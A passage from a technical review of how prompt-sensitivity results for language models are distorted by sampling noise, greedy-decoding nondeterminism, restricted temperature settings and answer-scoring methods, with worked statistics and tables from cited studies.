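Zhuo and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is essentially a reflection of the model's confidence. Greedy decoding partly guarantees this link, because a small change in the probabilities can alter an answer only if its lead over the alternatives is small. The table also shows a weaker gradient than the conclusion suggests, since confidence is highest for the most stable items but differs little among the other three groups.

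Near ties are a plausible explanation for InternLM2 7B's sensitivity to templates. On its most sensitive items, the leading token's probability averaged only 0.24. The right option's probability can't be higher than the leading token's, so it probably changed by no more than about 0.24 between templates, even though the recorded answer went from right to wrong.

Near ties can't explain the results for Mistral 7B. On its most sensitive items, the leading token's probability averaged 0.78. If the model got an item right under half the templates, and the leading token had a probability of 0.78 each time, the right option had a probability of 0.78 under the successful templates and at most 0.22 under the others, a difference of at least 56 percentage points. The same sensitivity score can therefore come from a small change in probability that reverses a near tie or from a large change in which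 answer the model favours. Distinguishing the two requires the probabilities or repeated sampling.

Low sensitivity can also come from consistent failure, which explains part of Llama 3 70B's low sensitivity on HumanEval. Llama averaged 70.8% with a sensitivity score of 0.07, while GPT-4o averaged 79.8% with a score of 0.15. Zhuo and colleagues looked at individual problems and found that Llama tended to fail the hard ones whatever the template, whereas GPT-4o often solved them under some templates and not others.

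They also found that worked examples in the prompt reduced sensitivity, and that the first example reduced it most. The effect of model size was less clear. Llama 3 70B was the most robust of the eight models, but the 7-, 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5 were about equally sensitive.

### What one sampled answer mixes together

Suppose a model samples its answers to 200 items under 10 prompt variants, and the probability of a correct answer is 0.7 for every item under every variant, so there is no prompt effect.

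A change in a single answer is very weak evidence here. Between any two variants, about 42 of the 200 items will go from right to wrong (0.7 × 0.3 = 21%), and about 42 others from wrong to right. The model's sensitivity score on the *ProSA* measure would be 0.42, but Zhuo and colleagues generally count a score below 0.1 as robust. They avoid this problem in their multiple-choice, maths and coding tests by decoding greedily.

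Averages over items are more reliable. The standard error of one variant's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.032,$$

or 3.2 points, and the standard error of the drop between two chosen variants is 4.6 points. The noise is as likely to make the drop too small as too large, so it does not bias the estimate. With 10,000 items, the standard error of the drop would be about 0.6 points. A large benchmark can therefore measure the average drop from a particular edit quite well with one sampled answer per item, provided that nobody chose the edit because of its result.

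The spread behaves differently, because it is never negative and so its errors can't cancel out. Among ten scores that vary only by chance, the gap between the best and the worst averages about 3.1 standard errors. Here that is 10 points, which could easily pass for a striking case of prompt sensitivity. With 20 runs per condition, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the expected spread to about 2.2. These are the expected spreads, in points, for different numbers of variants and runs, still with no prompt effect:

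| Variants | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 14.6 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 16.3 | 7.3 | 3.6 |

Testing more wordings makes a single-run benchmark look more thorough, but it also increases the spread that chance produces. The spreads in the table are somewhat high because they assume that all items are equally hard, which maximizes the noise for a given average accuracy. If half the items had a 0.95 probability of being answered correctly and half had 0.45, the average would still be 0.7, but the expected spread with ten variants and one run would be 8.4 points instead of 10.

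Noise can also hide how much of a spread is real. Suppose the ten variants' expected accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points. The true spread would then be about 6 points and the observed spread about 12, only 2 points more than chance would produce if wording had no effect.

*From Canonical to Complex* (2025) tests 17 prompts on its thermodynamics benchmark, with three runs each. Average accuracy ranged from 36% for the worst prompt to 54% for the best, and each three-run average had a standard error of about 3 points. The paper infers real prompt sensitivity because the 18-point range is much larger than 3 points. But if 17 averages differed only by chance, their expected range would be about 3.6 standard errors, or roughly 10 points. It would be nearly 13 if the paper calculated the standard error from each run's distance to its own prompt's average without correcting for the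 small number of runs. The prompts probably did differ, but the evidence is weaker than comparing 18 with 3 suggests.

One direct check is to compare how much answers change between prompts with how much they change when the same prompt is repeated. *Compared to What?* (2026) does this for edited descriptions of medical cases, using 10 samples per prompt at temperature 0.7. The null hypothesis is that answers to the original and edited prompts are interchangeable, as they would be if the edit had no effect. Rewriting the descriptions in uncertain or colourful language changed the answers by more than sampling noise on every task, for both models tested. Some other edits also exceeded the noise but had no more effect than an ordinary paraphrase, so exceeding the noise shows only that wording mattered in some way. Researchers cannot run this test on an individual item with a single answer per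 variant, because they have no repeated answers to compare.

### How a search for the worst prompt selects noise

Many robustness results concern the most damaging variant. In the example with ten equally good variants, the lowest score will be about 5 points below the average of 70% by chance alone. If the experimenter collected a new set of answers to that variant, the score would average 70%.

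A wider search makes the problem worse. The lowest of 100 such scores would be about 8 points below the average. If the model samples its answers, each step of an adversarial search like the ones in *PromptRobust* partly selects prompts that scored low by chance.

Real differences between prompts reduce the problem but do not remove it. If the variants' expected accuracies had a standard deviation of 2 points, the worst of ten would score about 5.9 points below average, but only about 1.6 of those points would remain in a retest. The rest is noise that looks like a prompt effect because the experimenter selected the lowest score.

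The distortion is greatest when researchers choose the worst wording separately for each item, because they choose before any averaging. If a model has a 0.7 probability of answering correctly under each of 11 wordings, the chance that all 11 sampled answers are right is 0.7¹¹, or 2%. Its "worst-prompt accuracy" would be 2% and its "best-prompt accuracy" almost 100%, even though the wording has no effect. If Cao and colleagues used sampled answers, some of the gap between the best and worst wordings came from random variation in sampling.

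Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling answers, but a search for the worst prompt variant can still pick one that looks bad only because of the items in the benchmark. Suppose each of ten variants changes whether the greedy answer is correct on 10% of the 200 items, and that the gains and losses would cancel out over all possible questions. They won't cancel exactly on these 200, and the worst variant will typically score about 3.4 points below the original prompt. Repeating the test on the same items would reproduce that gap exactly, even though the variant would do as well as the others on average on new items.

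### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues report what share of the variation in a model's answers comes from the prompt, which was about half for most of the open-weight models. To see what such a share contains, let $Y_{ivr}$ be 1 if run $r$ answers item $i$ correctly under variant $v$, and 0 if not. Its average over runs is the probability $p_{iv}$. The law of total variance divides the variance of any quantity into the variance between group averages and the average variance within groups. With each condition as a group, it gives

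$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_{i,v}(p_{iv}) + \mathbb{E}_{i,v}\left[p_{iv}(1-p_{iv})\right].$$

The last term is the sampling noise, since a result that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$. Applying the law again to the other term, this time with each item as a group, separates differences between items from differences between variants of the same item:

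$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i(\bar{p}_i)}_{\text{item}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\left[\operatorname{Var}_v(p_{iv})\right]}_{\text{prompt}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{i,v}\left[p_{iv}(1-p_{iv})\right]}_{\text{run}}$$

Here $\bar{p}_i$ is the average probability of a correct answer to item $i$ over all variants. The item part is large when some questions are much harder than others, the prompt part is large when the wording changes the probability of a correct answer, and the run part is large when repeated runs of the same prompt are often a mix of correct and incorrect answers.

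Romanou and colleagues derive the same three parts in an appendix. They assume that decoding was close to deterministic, which would make the run part negligible, so their analysis uses only two: the variance between items' average scores and the average variance between the variants of an item. With one run per variant, changing the variant also means taking a new draw, so the part labelled "prompt" includes any sampling noise.

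This can make a large difference. Suppose half the items have a probability of 0.95 and half 0.45, whatever the prompt. As the number of variants grows, the shares tend towards these values:

| Part | Three-part split | Two-part split, one sampled run |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.0625 (30%) | 0.0625 (30%) |
| Prompt | 0 (0%) | 0.1475 (70%) |
| Run | 0.1475 (70%) | Not separated |

The two-part split attributes 70% of the variance to a prompt that has no effect. With 16 versions of each item, the figure would be about 66%, because a little of the noise also makes the items' averages differ. A share like this doesn't require an unusual set of items. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example, the "prompt" share would approach two thirds as the number of versions grows.

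Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that when generation is random, their prompt component is only "an upper bound on variance attributable purely to perturbations". The bound is correct because variation between runs can only add to the total, but it isn't very informative if that variation might account for most of the total.

Under strictly greedy decoding, every $p_{iv}$ is 0 or 1, so $p_{iv}(1-p_{iv})$ is always zero and so is the run part. The figure is then exactly the variance that the wording causes in the greedy answers, for the items and variants tested. It is no longer an upper bound, and it sets no limit on the prompt's effect under sampling. In the example of 100 two-option items, with the original and the typo version as the two variants, the drop from 0.51 to 0.49 on 20 items gives a prompt variance of 0.05 for greedy answers and 0.00002 for sampled ones. The drop from 0.95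 to 0.55 on 60 items gives 0 for greedy answers and 0.024 for sampled ones.

The two-part share also combines two kinds of prompt effect. An edit may lower accuracy on most items, or it may raise accuracy on some items and lower it on others, leaving the average unchanged. Romanou and colleagues can't distinguish these cases with their statistical model because it treats each item as having its own set of variants. But they applied the same 15 edits to every item, so a different model would be able to distinguish them using the same data.

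Researchers don't always need to separate noise from prompt effects. Wang, whose split of variance Romanou and colleagues build on, lists prompt formatting as a source of noise in a model's predictions, alongside sampling. A combined measure is enough to estimate how often a model's success on a question will change when the next user words it differently. But finding out whether rewriting the prompt would help requires separating the two, because a new wording can't remove noise that the old wording didn't cause.

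### The fixed-effect fallacy

Haase and colleagues connect these problems to the fixed-effect fallacy, a known error in experimental psychology. A psychologist might test a treatment using a handful of faces or words, then analyse the results as if no others existed. Differences specific to those few examples can then look like an effect of the treatment. Haase and colleagues argue that researchers make a similar mistake when they treat one generated answer as representative of everything the model might produce for a prompt. If the analysis doesn't account for variation between runs, that variation can inflate the apparent effect of the prompt or the model.

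Their own analysis includes a term for each source. For the score of model $m$ on prompt $p$ in run $r$, they write

$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \epsilon_{mpr},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the model's effect and $\beta_p$ the prompt's, $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ allows a prompt to suit some models better than others, and $\epsilon_{mpr}$ is the variation between runs. With only one run for each model and prompt, the last two terms would always occur together, and no analysis could separate them. A prompt that suited one model unusually well would look the same as a lucky answer.

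The argument fits tests that sample one answer per condition, and it is strongest when few answers are averaged, as in a single creative task or a comparison of wordings on one item. Haase and colleagues go further and write that with one sample per prompt, any difference between prompts could equally come from sampling. That claim is too strong for a benchmark with thousands of items, where the noise in an average drop may be well under a point. Noise inflates the spread, the loss from the worst prompt and the two-part variance share, but it only makes an average drop less precise.

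The argument doesn't fit greedy decoding, even though Haase and colleagues say the benchmarks they criticise typically use temperature 0. Greedy decoding doesn't sample randomly from the model's distribution, so under ideal conditions a second run would give exactly the same answer. There is therefore no sampling noise to misattribute, and extra greedy runs would add no information. But the gap between greedy and expected accuracy would remain however many times the researchers repeated the test.

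The original form of the fallacy does apply to greedy tests in another way, because the items and wordings are only examples. If a researcher tests one set of typos on 200 questions and draws conclusions about typos in general, the analysis has to account for the uncertainty that comes from using only those typos and questions, which greedy decoding does not reduce.

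## Whether greedy decoding is repeatable, typical or available

Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but a model at temperature 0 often writes different texts for the same prompt, mostly because of how computers round numbers.

### How rounding changes an answer

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078, but adding either of them to 1.0 first gives exactly 1.0, because each is rounded away when added on its own. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total.

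A model's raw score for a token depends on many such sums. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into pieces, add them up in parallel and combine the results. The software that runs the model processes many users' requests together in a batch. As Xin, Feng and colleagues explain in *Detent* (2026), the software chooses how to split the sums partly by the size of the batch, so other people's requests can change the rounding in yours. Willison (2025) quotes a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which argues that this variation in batch size is the main reason model services give inconsistent answers. The unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, a more familiar explanation, matters much less.

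Rounding changes a greedy answer only when two tokens are nearly tied, but in BF16 nearly tied tokens can differ in probability by several percentage points. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, and greedy decoding chose "have". The ratio of the first two probabilities is 1.133, or exp(0.125), and 0.125 is the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. The lead of almost six percentage points in the first run therefore probably came from raw scores that were one rounding step apart, and in the second run the scores were probably equal.

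After such a switch, the rest of the answer can also change. According to *The Unseen Variable*, Thinking Machines used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to generate 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts.

### How far greedy scores move

Differences between output texts matter less to a benchmark if the final answer is the same. Yuan and colleagues tested this with four small open-weight models on five maths and programming benchmarks. Two are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across those settings, in percentage points, for three of the benchmarks.

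| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 (FP32) | MATH500, BF16 (FP32) | LiveCodeBench Easy, BF16 (FP32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 (0) | 1.04 (0.12) | 1.67 (0.37) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 (0) | 1.59 (0.23) | 2.31 (0.29) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 (0) | 0.83 (0) | 0.79 (0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 (0) | 0.94 (0.13) | 1.00 (0.25) |

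AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the 9.15 looks worse than it is. It is still remarkable for a supposedly deterministic test, since marking each problem right or wrong by coin flip would give a standard deviation of 9.1 points.

Yuan and colleagues also sampled from the same models at temperature 0.7. For the first model on AIME, the standard deviation across six settings was 1.7 points for averages of 16 runs and 0.4 points for averages of 64 runs. If the runs were independent, the standard deviation for a single run would be about 7 points based on the first figure, or 3 based on the second. These estimates are rough, but they don't suggest that a single greedy score was more stable than a single sampled one. The MATH500 results don't suggest it either. Across the four models, the implied standard deviation for one sampled run ranges from 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared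 with 0.8 to 1.6 for a greedy run.

Greedy scores are much steadier for larger models on an easier benchmark. Xin and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 30B with greedy decoding on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, varying only the server load across three levels. The text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3 and 484 for Llama, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16, respectively. Accuracy moved by 0.3 points for each model because most of the gains and losses cancelled out.

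A prompt test that reports average accuracy can therefore treat greedy decoding as nearly repeatable in some cases, but not for small reasoning models on small benchmarks. Given the MATH500 figures above, if the original and edited prompts were run in two different hardware settings, the measured drop in accuracy would have a standard deviation of 1.2 to 2.2 points even if the edit had no effect. Measures that count changed answers are more affected by this variation, because gains and losses can't cancel as they do in an average. For Qwen3 on GSM8K, 2.5% of the final answers changed when only the load changed, and a single-run test would attribute such changes to the prompt. Repeating a greedy test under different loads would reveal this variation but would not estimate expected accuracy.

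### The cost of exact repeatability

The simplest remedy is to calculate in FP32. In one comparison by Yuan and colleagues, more than 90% of a reasoning model's answers on MATH500 diverged at some point when the settings changed in BF16, but only 2.2% did in FP32. However, FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%.

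Another approach is batch-invariant inference, which fixes the order of the additions so that a request gets the same result whatever else is in the batch. When Thinking Machines used this method in its 1,000-answer experiment, all the answers were identical, but early versions were slow. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for running models, compared with the 61.5% that Thinking Machines had reported. The method can also slow other requests on a shared server. In a test from *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed deterministic output forced the whole batch onto the slower method and cut its throughput by 56%.

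Newer methods add much less delay. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another such program, more than doubles the response time, while keeping the shape of each batch constant adds only 5.4% to 6.9%. Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast calculations and fix the few values through which the batch influences them. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings. The built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long, although the longest delays came from overloaded servers with growing queues.

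These methods make an answer repeatable but no more representative of what the model would usually write. Xin and colleagues' system produces identical output only when the hardware, software and settings stay the same. Qwen3 scored 93.5% on GSM8K with one configuration and 94.2% with another. Each score would repeat exactly, but there is no more reason to treat one as the model's true greedy accuracy than the other.

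### Greedy scores and typical scores

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy scores with the average of 16 to 128 sampled runs at temperature 1, without excluding unlikely tokens. They tested seven models, all now old and none a reasoning model. The table shows four of them, with the greedy score first and the sampled average second.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GSM8K | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
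|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82.6 / 82.4 | 84.5 / 83.8 | 89.6 / 84.1 | 49.6 / 50.1 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 83.2 / 82.2 | 85.4 / 81.7 | 64.6 / 49.3 | 34.9 / 35.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 64.4 / 61.7 | 83.5 / 72.0 | 67.7 / 48.2 | 18.2 / 19.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.8 / 50.7 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 26.8 / 29.2 |

Greedy decoding did better than sampling on most tasks. Its lead was by far the largest on HumanEval, perhaps because one badly chosen token can break a program. The gap was small on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of multiple-choice questions. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares open-ended answers, sampling did better for six of the seven models.

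The decoding rule also changed the ranking of models. On HumanEval, Llama 3 8B ranked fourth of seven under greedy decoding and sixth under sampling. Song and colleagues note a similar reversal on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests. Qwen2 7B scored higher than Llama 3 8B under greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but lower on average under sampling (16.1 to 18.4).

Song and colleagues also describe a GSM8K problem that Qwen2 7B answered correctly under greedy decoding, although 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. In the problem, Manny's parents have paid $60 for ten karate classes and won't pay again if the cost comes to more than $10 per class he attends. The question is how many classes he can miss. He has to attend six, so the answer is four. In its greedy answer, the model reached four by subtracting the $6 price per class from the $10 limit and treating the result as a number of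 classes, though Song and colleagues present this as a success for greedy decoding. The sampled answers better reflect the model's ability to solve the problem.

The size of these gaps depends partly on the temperature. Zhang, Cai and Chen found no gap for Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K at temperature 0.7. Song and colleagues also found that preference training, where a model learns which of two answers people prefer, often reduced the variation between sampled runs. Newer models may therefore have smaller gaps than those in the table.

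Yuan and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the text of a reasoning model's greedy chain of thought may be less typical. They found that the two most probable tokens often had very similar probabilities, so the model may have been almost equally likely to write many other chains, though these may well reach the same answer.

None of this shows how the drop in score between prompt variants under greedy decoding compares with the drop under sampling. If greedy decoding added the same number of points under every variant, the two drops would be equal. Song and colleagues varied the decoding but not the prompt wording, so their results can't show whether the added points stay the same across variants.

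### Decoding that amplifies small edits

Research on diffusion language models has tested wording and decoding together. These models start with an answer that is all blanks and fill it in over many steps, in any order rather than from left to right. The decoding method determines which blanks the model fills at each step, and filling several at once makes the model faster.

In *Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model, on GSM8K problems in templates that differed by only a word or a few characters. Accuracy varied more between templates when the model filled several blanks at once than when it filled one, and most when it filled a fixed number of blanks per step regardless of how uncertain it was. The accuracy of Qwen3 8B, an ordinary left-to-right model, varied much less than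 that of the diffusion models.

This is probably because tokens chosen in the same step can't depend on one another. Mismatches between the answers to two near-identical prompts appeared early and then spread, much as they do after a near tie between tokens in a left-to-right model. But a diffusion model has to choose positions as well as tokens, so a small edit has more ways to alter the answer.

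Zhang, Ren and colleagues also compared seven decoding methods using templates taken from common practice. Filling one blank at a time scored between 71.7% and 77.3% on GSM8K, depending on the template. Elastic-Cache, a faster method, scored 1.9 points higher than filling one blank at a time in one GSM8K template but 4.0 points lower in a MATH500 template. Across pairs of templates, the methods' rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.54 for LLaDA 8B and 0.48 for a later version. Ignoring ties, changing the template therefore reversed the order of roughly one pair of methods in four. The experiments ran on a single GPU with a batch size of 1, so varying server load can't explain these reversals.

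The experiment shows that measured prompt sensitivity depends on both the model and the decoding method. It compares ways of filling in blanks, so it doesn't show that sampling would make an ordinary model less sensitive than greedy decoding does.

### Which models accept a temperature

Researchers can't decode greedily with many current commercial models, because the providers have removed the temperature setting or fixed it at its default. The table draws on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* and *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), and on AWS's model page *Claude Fable 5*. For Claude Sonnet 5, it uses the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which resells access to models. The evidence on GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 is weaker because it comes from users' tests in two OpenAI forum threads, *Request for Compatibility Matrix* and *Temperature in GPT-5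 models*.

| Model | Temperature setting | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Accepts non-default values | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Non-default values return an error | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No longer supported | OpenRouter |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.0 or unset | AWS |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | Restricted; users should leave it out | Anthropic |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can return an error | Anthropic |
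| GPT-5 mini and nano | Only 1 | *Temperature in GPT-5 models* |
| GPT-5.2 | Accepted with reasoning effort "none" | *Request for Compatibility Matrix* |

OpenAI applies the same rule to GPT-5.4 as to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 also doesn't return token probabilities with reasoning on, which would show how close an answer was to a tie. Among newer models, OpenAI lists "none" as an effort level for GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6.1 Sol. If the GPT-5.4 rule still applies, GPT-6.1 Sol has no greedy mode, and GPT-6.1 Terra has one only with reasoning off.

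Google has been less restrictive, at least with an older model. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets the temperature to 0.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can use any decoding rule.

If a model doesn't accept a temperature of 0, a test with one run per prompt variant records a single random draw for each item. Reasoning adds to the randomness because the model samples its chain of thought as well as its answer, and users can't turn reasoning off on Claude Fable 5.2. Romanou and colleagues could run Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0 for *Brittlebench*. Repeating their test on Fable 5.2 with one run per variant would compare Opus 4.5's greedy answers with Fable 5.2's sampled answers, so sampling noise could account for part of any difference in measured sensitivity.

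OpenRouter warns that it silently ignores a temperature sent to Claude Opus 4.7, so the request succeeds and a researcher may not notice that the setting had no effect. The researcher could then report "temperature 0" in good faith for answers sampled at the model's default temperature. Sending the same prompt several times wouldn't necessarily expose the problem, because rounding can also make answers differ at a true temperature of 0.

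### When greedy decoding is a good choice

Suppose a program sorts support tickets using an open-weight model with greedy decoding. Its developers need to know whether typos change the label it assigns. The probability of sampling another label doesn't matter for this, because the program doesn't sample. Ideally they would test it in the same number format and under a similar load as in deployment, so that the rounding is similar too.

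Greedy decoding also takes little compute. A test with 20 sampled runs per condition generates 20 times as many answers, and the same compute could cover more items or more wordings. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several sampled runs when there is enough compute, and using FP32 for a single greedy run. Since FP32 doubles the running time, that one greedy run takes about as long as two sampled runs in BF16.

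Repeatability is a weaker argument for greedy decoding than it used to be, because batch-invariant software with a fixed random seed makes sampled answers repeatable too. LMSYS lets users set a seed for each request, and Xin and colleagues exactly reproduced all 512 of their GSM8K answers, sampled at temperature 1, under different batches. But this requires control of the server. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed usually can't remove the variation from batching and rounding in a commercial service.

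## How answer scoring changes the measured sensitivity

A benchmark's method of marking answers right or wrong may work better with some prompts than with others. When several research teams kept decoding greedy but changed the scoring method or how complete the instructions were, much of the measured sensitivity disappeared. Greedy decoding involves no sampling noise, so at least part of the reported sensitivity came from the design of the tests.

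### Three ways to score an answer

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the capital of France, and Paris is option C. One scoring method doesn't let the model write anything. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and a program compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and records the most probable letter. This is fast and always produces an answer, even when all four letters are very unlikely. If the model was about to write "The capital is Paris", the letters might share a thousandth of the probability, and the most probable of them might not be C.

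A model's multiple-choice score can depend on whether the answer token includes a leading space. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" and " D" are different tokens, and researchers disagree about which to look up when scoring an answer. The prompt looks the same to a reader either way. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two choices for 15 models. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct leads Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% without the space, but Qwen leads by 83.2% to 82.6% with it. On HellaSwag, another multiple-choice benchmark, the choice changes Qwen's accuracy by over 11 points.

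Another method lets the model write its answer and then applies a text-matching rule, such as taking the letter after "the answer is". The rule fails if the model phrases its answer differently. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on ARC-Challenge, the rule failed to extract 97.6% of the answers from EuroLLM 1.7B but extracted practically all of those from the 9-billion-parameter version. A rule can also extract the wrong letter. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a program that took the first option letter in a model's explanation as its answer, which put the model 48 points away from its peers. Extraction is harder with reasoning models because they may mention several options before choosing one. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) gives an example in which different rules extract different answers from the same output.

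A second language model can also act as a judge. It receives the question, the correct answer and the response, and decides whether the response matches. A judge can accept "C", "Paris" and "the third one" as the same answer, but it adds a model call for every answer and makes mistakes.

*My Answer is C* (2024) found that option probabilities often misrepresent what instruction-tuned models write and are more sensitive to the prompt's format than the written answers are. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more robust to edits than option probabilities. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) measured how closely scoring methods agreed with human readers, with 100 as perfect agreement. When prompts let the model answer freely, option probabilities scored 74.7 and rules applied to the written answer scored 90.7. Those rules scored 97.9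 when the prompt specified an answer format.

### Re-scoring with a judge model

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity is an artefact of scoring. They used greedy decoding and 12 prompt templates per benchmark to test four open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. Of the multiple-choice templates, four number the options instead of lettering them, and five prescribe a form of reply, such as "The answer is [choice]". They scored the open-weight models' multiple-choice answers by option probabilities, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the written answers.

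The largest change they report is for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge. With option probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25%, which is what guessing would give, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores. That must be an error, because 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.03.)

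Twelve scores spaced evenly between 25% and 90% would have a standard deviation of only about 0.20, so the actual scores were probably bunched near the two ends. This would happen if the scoring worked for some templates and failed for others.

The table shows how similar the model rankings were across templates, measured by the average rank correlation between pairs of templates. The last column comes from a check by human readers.

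| Benchmark | Original scoring | Judge model | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | None | 0.81 | 88% |

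The correlations for the first three benchmarks cover only the four open-weight models. Including the commercial models raises the judged correlations to between 0.90 and 0.95, probably because those models are well ahead and rarely change places with the others. Among four models, one swap between neighbours in the ranking in three of the 12 templates would produce a correlation of about 0.92. Llama and Ministral were only about one point apart on ARC-Challenge, so a few swaps are unsurprising. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation was 0.50, so the ranking still depended heavily on the template.

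On NarrativeQA, the original method counted overlapping words, so "Fifty years" earned only half credit when the reference answer was "50 years". (The paper's text gives that method's correlation as 0.40, but its table gives 0.59.) On MATH, the original method simplified mathematical expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, and switching to a judge barely changed the results. A careful rule may therefore do as well as a judge. But the MATH templates differed less from one another, mostly in short labels such as "Problem" or "Task" and in the worked examples, so there may have been little sensitivity to find.

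In the multiple-choice comparison, the original method uses the probabilities of the options, while the judge scores a written answer. The improvement could therefore come from letting the model write, from the judge's flexibility, or from both. Applying a text-matching rule to the same written answers would have separated these explanations. The figures from Molfese and colleagues suggest that letting the model write accounts for much of the improvement.

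The choice of judge mattered little for six of the seven models on ARC-Challenge. For the seventh, Gemini, the standard deviation of scores across templates was 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own answers, but 0.5 points when GPT-4o mini judged them. The scoring method also affected an older model, Llama 2 7B. Switching from the original scoring to a judge cut its standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised its average accuracy from 37% to 56%.

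#### The human check

To check whether the judge was too generous, Hua and colleagues had three students mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. The students marked Gemma 2's answers on the multiple-choice benchmarks and GPT-4.1 mini's on the others, in each case under all 12 templates. The judge's verdicts closely matched the students' majority verdicts, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.92. Agreement was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the students agreed with one another only slightly more (0.69).

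On 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all wrong across templates. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. However, on the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. Rigid scoring can't explain these changes, because people had read the answers. Sampling noise can't explain them either, although rounding may have caused some.

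A question counts towards the 27% even if only one of the 12 answers differs from the rest, so two randomly chosen templates would disagree about correctness on between 4.5% and 15% of all questions. That corresponds to 0.045 to 0.15 on the sensitivity score that Zhuo and colleagues use in *ProSA*. They generally call scores below 0.1 robust, so the range falls on both sides of their threshold. On MATH, correctness changed on 32% of the sampled questions even though average accuracy was stable, so most of the gains and losses must have cancelled out.

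### Incomplete instructions

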